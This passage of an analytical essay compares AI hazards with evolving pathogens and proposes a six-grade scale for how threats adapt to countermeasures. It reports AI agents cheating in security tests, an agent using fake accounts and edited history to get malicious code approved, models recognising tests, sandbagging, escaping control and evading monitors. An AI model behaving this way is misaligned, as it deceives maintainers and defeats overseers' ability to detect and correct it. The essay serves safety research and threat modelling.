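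The story matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If the story drives the model's behaviour, changing the story should change the behaviour, and ordinary office work should be fairly safe. If the model is pursuing a result, it should behave much the same in a dull setting, and stop taking the shortcut when it no longer helps. Researchers can use Kenton and colleagues' test for agents to distinguish these explanations. They would first vary the story while keeping the shortcut equally useful, then make the shortcut useless while keeping the story the same. The misconfigured AISI task accidentally resembled half of this experiment. The story stayed the same, but the permitted route no longer worked, and the model looked for other routes.

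Boudry also argues that deception is a losing strategy for a model, because companies respond by retraining the model and selecting against deception in later versions. The drop from 39% to about 3% in the sandbox tests is what we would expect if he is right. But, as with Ofria's digital organisms, the same pressure also favours any version that is better at recognising tests. Boudry's argument holds as long as detection improves at least as fast as the models do. That is uncertain, because AISI found that neither the models' answers nor their written reasoning reliably reveals cheating.

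### How long safeguards hold against people

Human attackers are easier to study than a model's motives, because a tester can hire experts and measure how long they take to defeat a safeguard. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse on two leading AI systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the later system's. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations.

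That description is too general, because the comparison covers only two systems and one heavily defended subject. AISI found that safeguards were still much easier to defeat in other recent systems and for other kinds of harmful request, and its experts defeated the safeguards of every system they tested. The 10 minutes also don't measure how quickly people can invent an attack, because the experts used a weakness that was already public, much as bacteria can take up a resistance gene from another species. They had to develop a new attack for the later system.

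The hours experts need to defeat a safeguard don't show how long it will last in use. A safeguard that takes seven hours to defeat could fail on its first day or last for months, depending on how many capable people want to defeat it and whether they share the result. Estimating a countermeasure half-life would require dates for when safeguards entered real use and when they were defeated, and would have to include safeguards that still work.

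More capable models weren't noticeably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Resistance depended on how much effort the developer had put into building and testing the defences. After a successful attack, the developer can repair the safeguard for everyone at once if the model runs on its own computers, but it can't repair copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

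## The dispute over whether AI systems could evolve like pathogens

Downloaded copies of an AI model that the developer can't repair would be a bigger problem if they could multiply and change without human help. A tool that removed most of them might leave behind the ones best able to avoid removal, just as an antibiotic can leave behind resistant bacteria. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to evolve this way.

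### Hendrycks's argument from competition

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that evolution would tend to make AI systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich summarise his argument in *The Selfish Machine?* before criticising it. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of the three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in reproductive success, and heredity. AI systems arguably meet all three, since many exist, some do better than others, and developers carry features of the successful ones into later systems.

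Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, because looking after itself helps an animal reproduce in almost any environment. Helping others evolves only in special cases, such as between relatives or between partners who return favours. Hendrycks doubts that these cases would cover AI systems far more capable than people. He also expects competition to push companies and governments to hand more decisions to whichever agents work best, and he thinks those agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. This could happen without anyone intending it, and it could happen quickly because software generations are so short.

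Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking depends on the system understanding why power would be useful. In Hendrycks's argument, a system without that understanding could still resist shutdown because it descended from versions that people had failed to shut down.

### Darwinian spaces and domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed the aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, and Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's conclusion follows only if the selection is blind.

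They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who in 2009 proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately offspring copy their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses, for example, are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves but don't mutate.

AI development is also some distance from the central cases of Darwinian evolution. Developers borrow ideas from unrelated systems, redesign large parts at once and can partly predict what a change will do. When intelligent agents direct more of an evolutionary process, Boudry and Friederich consider it less Darwinian and see less reason to expect selfishness. They think control over selection matters more than control over variation. A plant breeder who irradiates seeds gets random mutations but still chooses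 which plants to keep.

This framework helps predict which traits will evolve, but not how well a hazard will adapt to countermeasures. When an engineer redesigns a computer virus to get past a filter, the virus becomes harder to stop even though its evolution is less Darwinian. People building a threat model therefore can't treat less Darwinian evolution as a sign of safety.

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when it escapes that control. By this standard GPT-4 was domesticated, since GPT-5 did not result from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild. They stress that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for lethality, as people have bred dogs to fight. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be a grave danger if they reproduced without supervision and competed for resources.

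Competition between companies might weaken this human control. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer in a competitive market. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at the airline Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. This comparison works best for failures that customers can see, such as plane crashes. A language model may have a flaw that even its developer hasn't found. Boudry and Friederich accept that this matters for safety, but point out that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, although they sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

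### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed the subject in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

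Boudry describes some of their examples. Developers already breed prompts and whole models by making variants and keeping the best. In an experiment called Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without a human choosing the winners. Parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites, though only inside a sandbox.

The three authors think evolving greater complexity may be a more important milestone for AI than matching human intelligence. They also expect its evolution to be less blind than a pathogen's. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits and improve itself by design. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria that take up resistance genes from other species. A language model might predict which function it needs to survive, then find code that provides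 it.

They compare AI with pathogens most closely when they discuss containment. They write that an imperfect measure against an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it selects most strongly for the ability to evade it. They give antibiotics as an example and expect the same of any less than 100% effective attempt to control evolvable AI. They therefore want humans to keep complete control over the reproduction of AI systems.

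### Who controls reproduction

Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but thought Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it is. They defended their position in *Reply to Boudry* in July 2026.

One disagreement concerns the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and his co-authors described techniques like this as edging closer to an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding because people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents the system picks to modify.

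He seems right about the classification, but Müller and colleagues reply that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, people can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails disastrously once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure, but a billion uses would produce about 1,000 failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that dog breeders also selected for visible traits without knowing the underlying biology. That is true, but a developer may copy a bad model to millions of users before anyone notices, while a breeder's mistake produces one bad litter.

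GenProg's empty-list program shows that full control over reproduction isn't enough, because the accuracy of the selection also matters.

The two sides also disagree about whether greater intelligence makes a domesticated system harder to control. Müller and his co-authors argue that people bred farm animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect control, while developers select AI systems for abilities that could close the gap between them and the people who control them. Boudry's counterexample is chess computers, which have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, as Boudry and Friederich themselves point out, so the example shows that skill at one task can grow safely but leaves open whether broader abilities will.

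### Many selectors and blind selection

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Müller and his co-authors argue that this looks more like ecology than breeding, because many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which versions spread. Even if companies select for docility, online platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to get past filters.

Boudry compares this with medieval crops and dog breeds, which came from the separate choices of thousands of people. He thinks having many breeders makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in the same dangerous direction, because the breeders' preferences differ. If someone breeds an AI system to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's aims, as it does with cigarettes.

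But different preferences cancel out only where users disagree. Suppose half want talkative agents and half want terse ones, but all keep using whichever agents are still running after a security update. Talkativeness may not change much overall, but the ability to survive updates will spread even if nobody was looking for it. Darwin called something similar unconscious selection. Many users can therefore act as breeders for the traits they notice while unintentionally selecting for others.

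### How close uncontrolled copying is

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting security flaws, but they acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. Exact copying wouldn't meet Lewontin's conditions, and the copies would also have to keep running long enough for selection to act.

Boudry thinks this would take a very long time. The virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage with a long history of selection in wild animals, whereas AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues agree that evolvable AI may be only in its early stages. But they say that any estimate of the timing should be treated with caution, because companies reveal little about their work and because progress may speed itself up. They argue that if the possible harm includes the collapse of society,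 governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider plausible.

Boudry objects that precaution has downsides of its own. Several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine because of rare blood clots, for example, although the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine. Still, both sides would ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. They disagree mainly about how urgent the danger is and how strictly to regulate the work that might lead to it.

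Müller and colleagues also argue that deception, however it arises, could give AI systems leverage over people and so help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future copies don't depend on the outcome. That may be true of a single conversation, but deception does benefit a version of a model if it helps that version do well in safety tests and the developer keeps it as a result.

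### Simulations of selection

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) explores what happens when developers repeat that kind of selection over many generations. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value, which may be good or bad for the world, and an alignment signal, which affects the model's test score. Models with higher scores have more descendants. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it is harmful but improves the score.

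The correlation between value and signal, ρ, represents how good the test is. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% for a test that reveals nothing about value (ρ = 0) and about 10% for a good one (ρ = 0.8). With the useless test, selection raised the average share from 25% to 35%, because it removed beliefs that looked bad and about half of those that looked good were harmful. With a perfect test (ρ = 1), no deceptive beliefs remained. In this version, the quality of the test affected the final share much more than how strongly selection favoured high scores, which made little difference.

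A later version drew beliefs from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. The difference between these figures overstates the effect of selection, because some beliefs from the neutral group also count as deceptive.

Eicher then tried several remedies. Better detection alone reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs didn't significantly reduce deception and lowered the models' true value. Using both together, in a population with mutation, cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points without a significant change in scores. Eicher didn't test these three elements in pairs, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

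*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates a world in which humans have lost all control of AI agents. A hundred farms, each run by a language model with a short written constitution, grow barley or hops and trade with one another to make beer. They can send the beer to humans or spend it on expansion. New farms inherit the constitutions of the farms that founded them, so generosity tends to disappear. Farms slowed this decline by refusing to trade with selfish partners. The most effective constitution applied its strictest trading rules only while sharing was common, and led to about a quarter more beer for humans than the other two that restricted trade. Alignment still declined over time.

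Both simulations show that selection can favour bad behaviour in systems that aren't planning to deceive anyone. But their designers chose the rules of inheritance and the rewards, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real AI development. Each belief in Eicher's simulation also keeps a fixed value and has no capacity to work out what a test is for.

### A theorem about penalties

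In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) proved under what conditions a penalty favours real compliance over evasion. Their model defines an AI system as self-directed if it uses all its resources to replicate. Humans penalise systems they judge to be self-directed by limiting their copying. In response, a system can stay self-directed, comply by spending some of its resources on helping humans, spend resources on looking compliant, or spend them on copying itself outside human control.

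In one example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, only looking compliant reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%. Humans misjudge 10% of the self-directed and compliant systems, but never catch those that only look compliant or those that escape. The table shows each type's growth as a percentage of what it would be without these reductions or any penalties.

| Penalty for systems judged self-directed | Self-directed | Compliant | Only looks compliant | Escapes control |
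|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% |
| 30% | 73% | 87% | 85% | 80% |
| 90% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 80% |

Truly compliant systems grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Self-directed systems grow fastest with the smallest penalty. With the largest penalty, systems that only look compliant grow fastest, because humans misjudge some truly compliant systems and penalize them.

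Under the same formulas, the upper limit would disappear if humans misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%. Compliance would then win at any penalty above about 11%, including a complete ban on copying. But if looking compliant were less of a burden than complying, no penalty would favour real compliance. So imperfect control can select for good behaviour if errors are rare enough and evasion is burdensome enough. That burden may shrink over time, much as further mutations restored the growth of Baym's resistant bacteria.

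Removing the controls can undo their effect. Suppose aligned systems give up 5% of their growth in each cycle of training and use, humans help all systems equally, and major failures are rare. After 50 cycles, the ratio of aligned to self-directed systems would fall to about 8% of its starting value. But selection can favour some helpfulness even without penalties. If a fault disables all copies of a system at once, humans may repair the systems that have helped them. If this happens in 2% of cycles and helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, selection in the model favours helping up to 20% of the time.

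Given these results, Boudry's point that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts is reassuring only while AI systems depend on people. In one version of the model, AI systems that can't recover from failures without human help never drive the human population to zero, because they decline along with it. Systems that can repair themselves and grow fast enough on their own may drive it to zero.

Lo and Zhao say that their thresholds aren't forecasts. Their theorem is only as realistic as its assumptions, and the systems it describes inherit responses to control without reasoning about control.

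### Weak safeguards and low doses

Chassang also compares weak safeguards with low doses of antibiotics. A dose too low to stop ordinary bacteria can still favour resistant ones. In the same way, an AI agent that repeatedly meets a weak safeguard can learn how to get around it. Its method can then spread to unrelated agents through files, prompts or code, as resistance genes spread between bacterial species. Chassang concludes that laboratories running experiments with poor security make everyone else less safe.

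Neither Chassang's simulation nor the accompanying proofs test this analogy. One difference is that a low dose only changes which bacteria have descendants, whereas an agent can learn from a single failure. Weak safeguards could therefore do more harm in AI than low doses do in medicine, but only if something preserves what the agent learned. For that reason, Chassang recommends tracking the files a rogue agent has created or used and making them inaccessible.

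In the models that Blanquart reviewed, the risk of antibiotic resistance peaks at an intermediate dose, so a weaker dose isn't always worse. Similarly, an AI agent would learn little from a safeguard too weak for it to notice. The greater danger may come from a safeguard that blocks most attempts but lets the agent keep trying and shows it why each attempt failed.

Chassang suggests reserving some of the strongest AI models for monitoring, as doctors reserve some antibiotics, so that other agents can't adapt to them. This would work well against an opponent that adapts only through exposure, but an agent able to reason ahead could prepare for a monitor it had only read about. Chassang recognises this limit and so adds a second comparison, to insurgents, who plan and hide among a larger population. Other AI agents might report a rogue one, as civilians sometimes report insurgents.

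### When containment backfires

Imperfect containment makes a population harder to contain only if its members vary in their ability to get past the containment, that ability is heritable, and it helps them more than it harms them. The population must also last long enough for a variant with this ability to appear and spread.

A made-up outbreak shows how much the last condition matters. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program are spreading, and each makes two new copies before it stops running. A removal tool catches 60% of the new copies before they can replicate. Each copy then leaves 0.8 successors on average, so the outbreak shrinks and eventually ends, even though the tool misses 40% of them. The outbreak produces about 11,000 copies in total, including the original ones. If one copy in a million can evade the tool, there is about a 1% chance that the outbreak includes one that can. If the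 tool instead arrives when ten million copies are spreading, the expected number of evaders is about 110.

The biological record also counts against "bound to". Most human vaccines have worked for decades despite being imperfect, and refuges seem to have halted the spread of a resistance mutation in Chinese cotton bollworms. If Müller and his co-authors mean only that imperfect control gives evasive variants an advantage, they are often right, but the advantage has no effect if no such variant exists. This matters for policy because there would be little point in adopting partial control if it always defeated itself. In the example, a tool that misses 40% of copies usually ends the outbreak.

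Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins for good, and points out that computer viruses have never caused a true catastrophe in decades of competition with antivirus software. But people design most of those viruses, so this record is better evidence about human attackers than about evolving software.

Refuges would probably help little against self-copying AI, because software can copy itself exactly, without the mating that would dilute its resistance. The lessons from vaccines apply better, because defenders can act while there are few copies and use several independent barriers.

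Even these advantages depend on evasion being rare. The one-in-a-million figure assumes that copies change at random. A language model that could work out why the tool caught other copies, and find code to avoid it, might succeed in a few attempts. Containment would then fail even in a small outbreak, because a single copy could find a way to evade the tool without selection among copies.

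## A graded scale for AI threat models

A removal tool that keeps randomly changing software in check can fail against software that plans. A threat model therefore needs to record how a hazard adapts, separately from how much harm it could do. Several published schemes grade AI threats or the failures behind them, but none ranks hazards by how they get past countermeasures.

### What published schemes grade

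Rana and Singh want regulators to assess the whole system around an AI model and to ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" They would look for five properties:

- **Replication:** the system can start new copies of itself.
- **Heredity:** prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- **Variation:** something changes them, such as further training or merging two models.
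- **Selection:** some versions do better than others, for example on benchmarks, in the market or at avoiding removal.
- **Access:** the system can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, rented computers or robots.

These properties measure evolvability (whether selection could act on the system at all), not how well the system would get past a particular safeguard. An AI agent that never copied itself couldn't evolve, but it might still plan its way past a filter.

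Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, grade outcomes instead. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, 12 of them detailed enough for a cost estimate. They call an event a "deviation" if it is easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can eventually contain it. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Of the 12 detailed scenarios, eight were bounded and four were strict.

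The scheme rates severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Persistence is different from adaptation, since radioactive fallout is very persistent but doesn't adapt. An AI agent that constantly adapted to get past every new filter on a shopping website would still count as a deviation because it did little damage.

RAND, an American research organisation, grades attackers by their resources. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five classes of operation, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the theft of research ideas. The lowest class is roughly one person with some security expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The middle class is about ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the highest is about 1,000 experts with years and up to $1 billion.

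All these attackers are human and can plan, but not all of them do. The lowest class includes experienced hackers who send the same attack to everyone. They don't need to study any one defence or change the attack when a target blocks it.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, classify the ways in which a measure can fail. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they use it to make decisions. It takes four forms:

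- **Regressional:** the measure is partly luck, so choosing the highest scores also selects for luck. If luck and ability vary equally and follow bell curves, people who score 20 points above average are only 10 points above average in ability.
- **Extremal:** the measure works in ordinary conditions but not in extreme ones, like a wind gauge that reads too low in a storm.
- **Causal:** acting on the measure changes what it was measuring. Someone who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind will slow that wind down.
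- **Adversarial:** another agent with different goals makes the measure fail.

These are types of failure, not steps on a scale, and they often occur together. Only the adversarial form requires an opponent. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a 2022 study of how AI models exploit imperfect measures of quality, left out the adversarial form because its models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the measure. The paper warned that its results might stop holding once models could.

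One of Manheim and Garrabrant's equations describes planning against a known rule especially well. Suppose, as an invented example, that a firm hires whoever scores best at interview, and that the score is ability plus confidence:

firm's score = ability + X

Here X is +1 for confident candidates and −1 for shy ones. A dishonest recruiter draws up the shortlist and wants the firm to hire the recruiter's friends. Let F be +1 for a friend and −1 for a stranger. The recruiter shortlists candidates for whom

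F × X = +1

The recruiter shortlists the confident friends and the shy strangers. If the four kinds of candidate are equally common, half the people on the shortlist are strangers, so it looks fair. The shortlist helps the recruiter only because the firm will then favour confident candidates, and all the confident candidates on it are friends.

Something similar has happened in electricity markets that set prices by a known method. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes how the owner of power plants or power lines can time maintenance to move prices in its favour, as the American energy company Enron legally did.

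The closest published precedent for a scale of adaptation comes from biology. *Everybody Lies* (Šekrst, 2022) takes four levels of deception that Robert Mitchell proposed in 1986 and applies them to bacteria, plants and fungi as well as animals. At the lowest level, a harmless butterfly looks like a bad-tasting one because selection favoured the resemblance. At the second, another animal's presence triggers the deception, as when a bird called the killdeer pretends to have a broken wing. At the third, animals learn to deceive by trial and error, and at the highest, they act on what they think another animal believes. The levels are ordered by how deception arises, which is close to what a threat model needs, but they cover only deception and leave out hazards that don't respond at all.

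### Six grades of adaptation

The scale below extends Mitchell's ordering with Dennett's four kinds of creature and evidence from medicine, farming, crime, war and AI tests. It is a new synthesis, and nobody has tested it.

| Grade | Biological or human case | AI counterpart | Evidence that identifies it | Defensive assumption that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No response | Spilled radioactive material | Random errors that are equally common after a new safeguard | Failures change only through wear or chance | None about adaptation, though the defender may have misjudged the hazard |
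| 1. Selection among existing variants | Pneumococcus types that were already present and spread after vaccination | Existing models that users keep because they get through a filter | Samples from before the countermeasure contain the successful variant | The mix of variants will stay the same |
| 2. Selection with new or borrowed variation | *E. coli* that evolved to cross bands of antibiotic | Modified or merged models that spread because they get through | The successful variant is new, and investigators can trace its ancestors or the source of a borrowed part | Covering every known variant is enough |
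| 3. Trial and error within one episode | An animal that avoids bait after it has made the animal ill | An agent that tries one route after another during a task | One individual changes its method after failing, without retraining | Adaptation takes many generations |
| 4. Planning against a known countermeasure | Enron's timing of maintenance | An agent that invents supporters to win over a reviewer | A step that helps only because of the countermeasure, with no history of trial and error behind it | Many visible failures will come before a success |
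| 5. Anticipation and concealment | State-backed hackers who stay hidden for years | A model that does badly in a test so that its developer keeps it in use | Preparation for a countermeasure not yet in place, and deliberate hiding from the defender | Behaviour under observation predicts behaviour elsewhere |

"No response" means no response that defeats the countermeasure. A model that stops reaching outside its sandbox once someone explains the rules still belongs in this grade, because its behaviour changed in the way the defender wanted.

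A countermeasure that covers every existing variant should keep working against a grade 1 hazard, which can draw only on those variants. A grade 2 hazard can also produce or borrow new ones, so the defender has to keep watching for them. Both grades are possible in both breeder and ecosystem scenarios. Public AI models make borrowing easy, because people can merge two models or attach an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour.

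Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, adapters and merges. Such records would help investigators tell grade 1 from grade 2, much as old bacterial samples show whether a resistance gene existed before the drug.

Concealment alone doesn't put a hazard at grade 5. Barnyard grass that resembles rice belongs at grade 2, because selection produced the resemblance. Ofria's organisms belong there too, even though halting during the test helped them only because of the test. Selection can produce a step that exploits a countermeasure, but normally only after many other variants have failed, so the evidence for grade 4 includes the lack of a history of trial and error.

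A threat at a higher grade doesn't always have the capacities of the lower grades. For example, a single AI agent that plans but never reproduces is at grade 4, yet it can't adapt in the ways that define grades 1 and 2. RAND's classes are different, since each by definition has all the capacities of those below it. If a hazard adapts in more than one way, the threat model should list each way, because they may require different defences.

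Speed needs a separate entry because it doesn't rise or fall with the grade. Among grade 2 cases, Baym's *E. coli* took ten days to reach and cover the strongest band of trimethoprim, while penicillin resistance took four years to appear in patients. Russia's improved antennas are grade 4, and the first reports of the eight-element and 12-element versions came 13 months apart.

### Where two AI behaviours fit

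In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to try to get malicious code approved, which fits grade 4 best. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the agent first researched the software's maintainers. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

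The countermeasure here was human review. False supporters are useful only for persuading a person, so the agent was evidently responding to how the review worked rather than just trying things at random.

It is less clear whether the behaviour reached grade 5. Creating the identities before anyone had objected suggests anticipation, but the agent edited its activity only after the challenge. We also don't know whom it thought it was deceiving. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. If the agent believed the maintainer was simulated, misleading the maintainer doesn't show that it was hiding anything from its testers.

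That belief wouldn't lower the grade to 3, because the plan targeted the reviewer's decision whether or not the reviewer was real. It doesn't fully excuse the model either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

The cheating that AISI recorded in its cybersecurity tests is grade 3 or 4. Models sometimes tried more than one forbidden method in a single attempt, which is enough for grade 3. Grade 4 would require evidence that a model chose its method because it understood how the testers enforced the rules. Some models knew they were breaking a rule, but that doesn't show that they had planned a way around its enforcement.

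Biologists have had the same difficulty with animals. Šekrst describes a captive gorilla who lured her keeper to the cage by acting as if her arm were stuck. The gorilla may have expected him to believe that she was trapped. Or she may have learned that he came when she held her arm that way, without any idea of what he believed. Mitchell counted the case as trial and error, but Šekrst considers the highest level a feasible alternative.

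An AI model's trial and error may have happened in training, where testers never saw it. A method that looks like a clever plan on the first attempt could be a habit that training rewarded thousands of times. This doubt is weaker for the fake accounts, because the agent adjusted to a particular person's objections. Whether the model is planning or repeating a habit matters most when a defender introduces an unfamiliar countermeasure, because a planner can make a new plan when a habit would probably fail.

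### Why one model can have different grades

Neither placement is a grade for the model itself, because how much harm a model can do depends partly on influences outside it. Stix and colleagues list three. The deployment context is the task and environment in which people use the model. Affordances are the opportunities that the environment offers, such as internet access, and permissions are what the model has authority to do with them.

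All three can change the grade. Without the internet access that AISI allowed in the July test, the agent would have had no maintainer to deceive. Even with that access, the vast majority of the 122 runs, across seven models, went as intended. AISI also found that faulty instructions in a number of runs led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Those faults can't fully explain the misbehavior, because the agent also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

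An opponent's grade also depends on what it can see. In the paging example, an adversary that couldn't see the algorithm's random choices gained nothing from being cleverer. Likewise, a capable planner that knows nothing about a safeguard may have to use trial and error, which would put it at grade 3. The same planner would be at grade 4 if someone had published how the safeguard works.

The grade also depends on what the threat model includes in the system. A chatbot that gives a single answer is at grade 0 for that exchange, but a system made up of the chatbot and a user who keeps rewording refused requests is at grade 3 or higher.

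Memory can extend adaptation beyond a single run. In the July test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left. The models' weights hadn't changed, but the later runs started with the results of earlier ones. A threat model that treated each run as a fresh start would not have covered this. Some systems are built to keep what they learn. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run.

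A useful entry in a threat model would therefore give the grade along with the system, setting, countermeasure and period. The entry for the fake accounts might read, "Mythos 5 with open internet access and hacking filters off, against human code review, within one run: grade 4, possibly 5."

### One number for several properties

A single grade hides some differences. RAND acknowledges this about its own classes, which reduce funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access to "a single scale". Its middle class contains both criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the two belong together because robust defence against either takes a similar level of investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

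The same defence partly works for grades of adaptation. Hazards share a grade if they undermine the same assumption, even when they differ in other ways. But speed, directedness, foresight and concealment can vary independently, so a single number can't show all four. Grade 5 combines foresight and concealment, so an opponent that prepares years ahead without hiding it doesn't fit it neatly. A note beside the grade can record these differences, as it does for speed.

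A higher grade is also not always more dangerous. Suppose only one combination in ten million opens a lock. A burglar who tries one every ten seconds is at grade 3 and would need more than three years to try them all. At the same odds, an infection of a billion bacteria has about 100 resistance mutations before treatment starts. The bacteria are at a lower grade but make far more attempts. Anyone who uses the grades to decide which threat to tackle first also needs to know how many attempts each threat involves and how much harm one success would do.

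### When a hazard looks safer than it is

A more serious problem is that a grade 5 system could look like a grade 0 system, because a model that hides its intentions well and one with nothing to hide may both pass every test.

Passing such tests may not even be reassuring. Suppose that one model in ten is concealing something and always passes, while the other nine each have a 95% chance of passing. Among the models that pass, the share that are concealing something is

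0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 10.5%

The test has slightly raised the chance that a model is concealing something, because only honest models ever fail it.

Records of human attackers have the same gap. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced, persistent hackers go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of detected attacks would therefore underestimate what the most capable attackers do. The gap may be growing for AI, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

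But defenders can't treat every well-behaved system as a hidden planner. If good behaviour counted as evidence of concealment, nothing a system did could lower its grade, and defenders would spend heavily on protection against hazards that can't plan.

It is better to record both the highest grade a hazard has shown and the highest grade defenders can't rule out. Only knowledge of how the hazard works can lower the second grade. We know from physics that a chemical spill can't plan, and from biology that bacteria can't, however well either seems to resist a countermeasure. Nobody understands large AI models well enough to rule out grade 5, so a capable agent that has behaved perfectly might be recorded as "grade 0 shown, grade 5 not ruled out".

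That is a very wide range, but it is more informative than a grade of 0 alone. It gives a defender reason not to rely on the agent's good record where a failure would be severe. AISI (2026) similarly holds that the environment for its own tests must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

Recognising a test shouldn't raise the grade by itself, because a model could recognise every test and still behave the same way when it isn't being tested. Cheema distinguishes this awareness from "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

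### How exact the grades are

Numbers can also make a rough judgement look like a measurement. Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries between their categories aren't exact, but their chart still gives each scenario a position from 0 to 100. The scale is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples of cost. The $1.4 billion threshold is at 62 and the top of the scale, $550 trillion, is at 100. A reader could easily conclude that the threshold is more than halfway to the worst outcome, when the top figure is about 390,000 times larger.

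Every scenario also has the same score on both of the chart's axes, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. They explain that persistence was too hard to estimate separately and invite other researchers to find a better method.

The six grades are only a ranking. The step from 0 to 1 isn't the same size as the step from 4 to 5, so an average of 3.5 would have no meaning. "Grade 3 or 4" means the evidence fits either description, not that the hazard is halfway between them. It is unknown how often two analysts would give the same case the same grade.

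Experts may find it hardest to agree about the top of the scale. When RAND asked experts which attacks different classes of attacker could carry out, they agreed much more about the three lower classes than about the two higher ones. RAND's published scores are a rough centre of expert opinion, not calculated averages.

The AI evidence is also thin. Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but these runs weren't independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted to a sustained effort by one agent. The incident shows that grade 4 behaviour is possible, but 21% is not an estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere.

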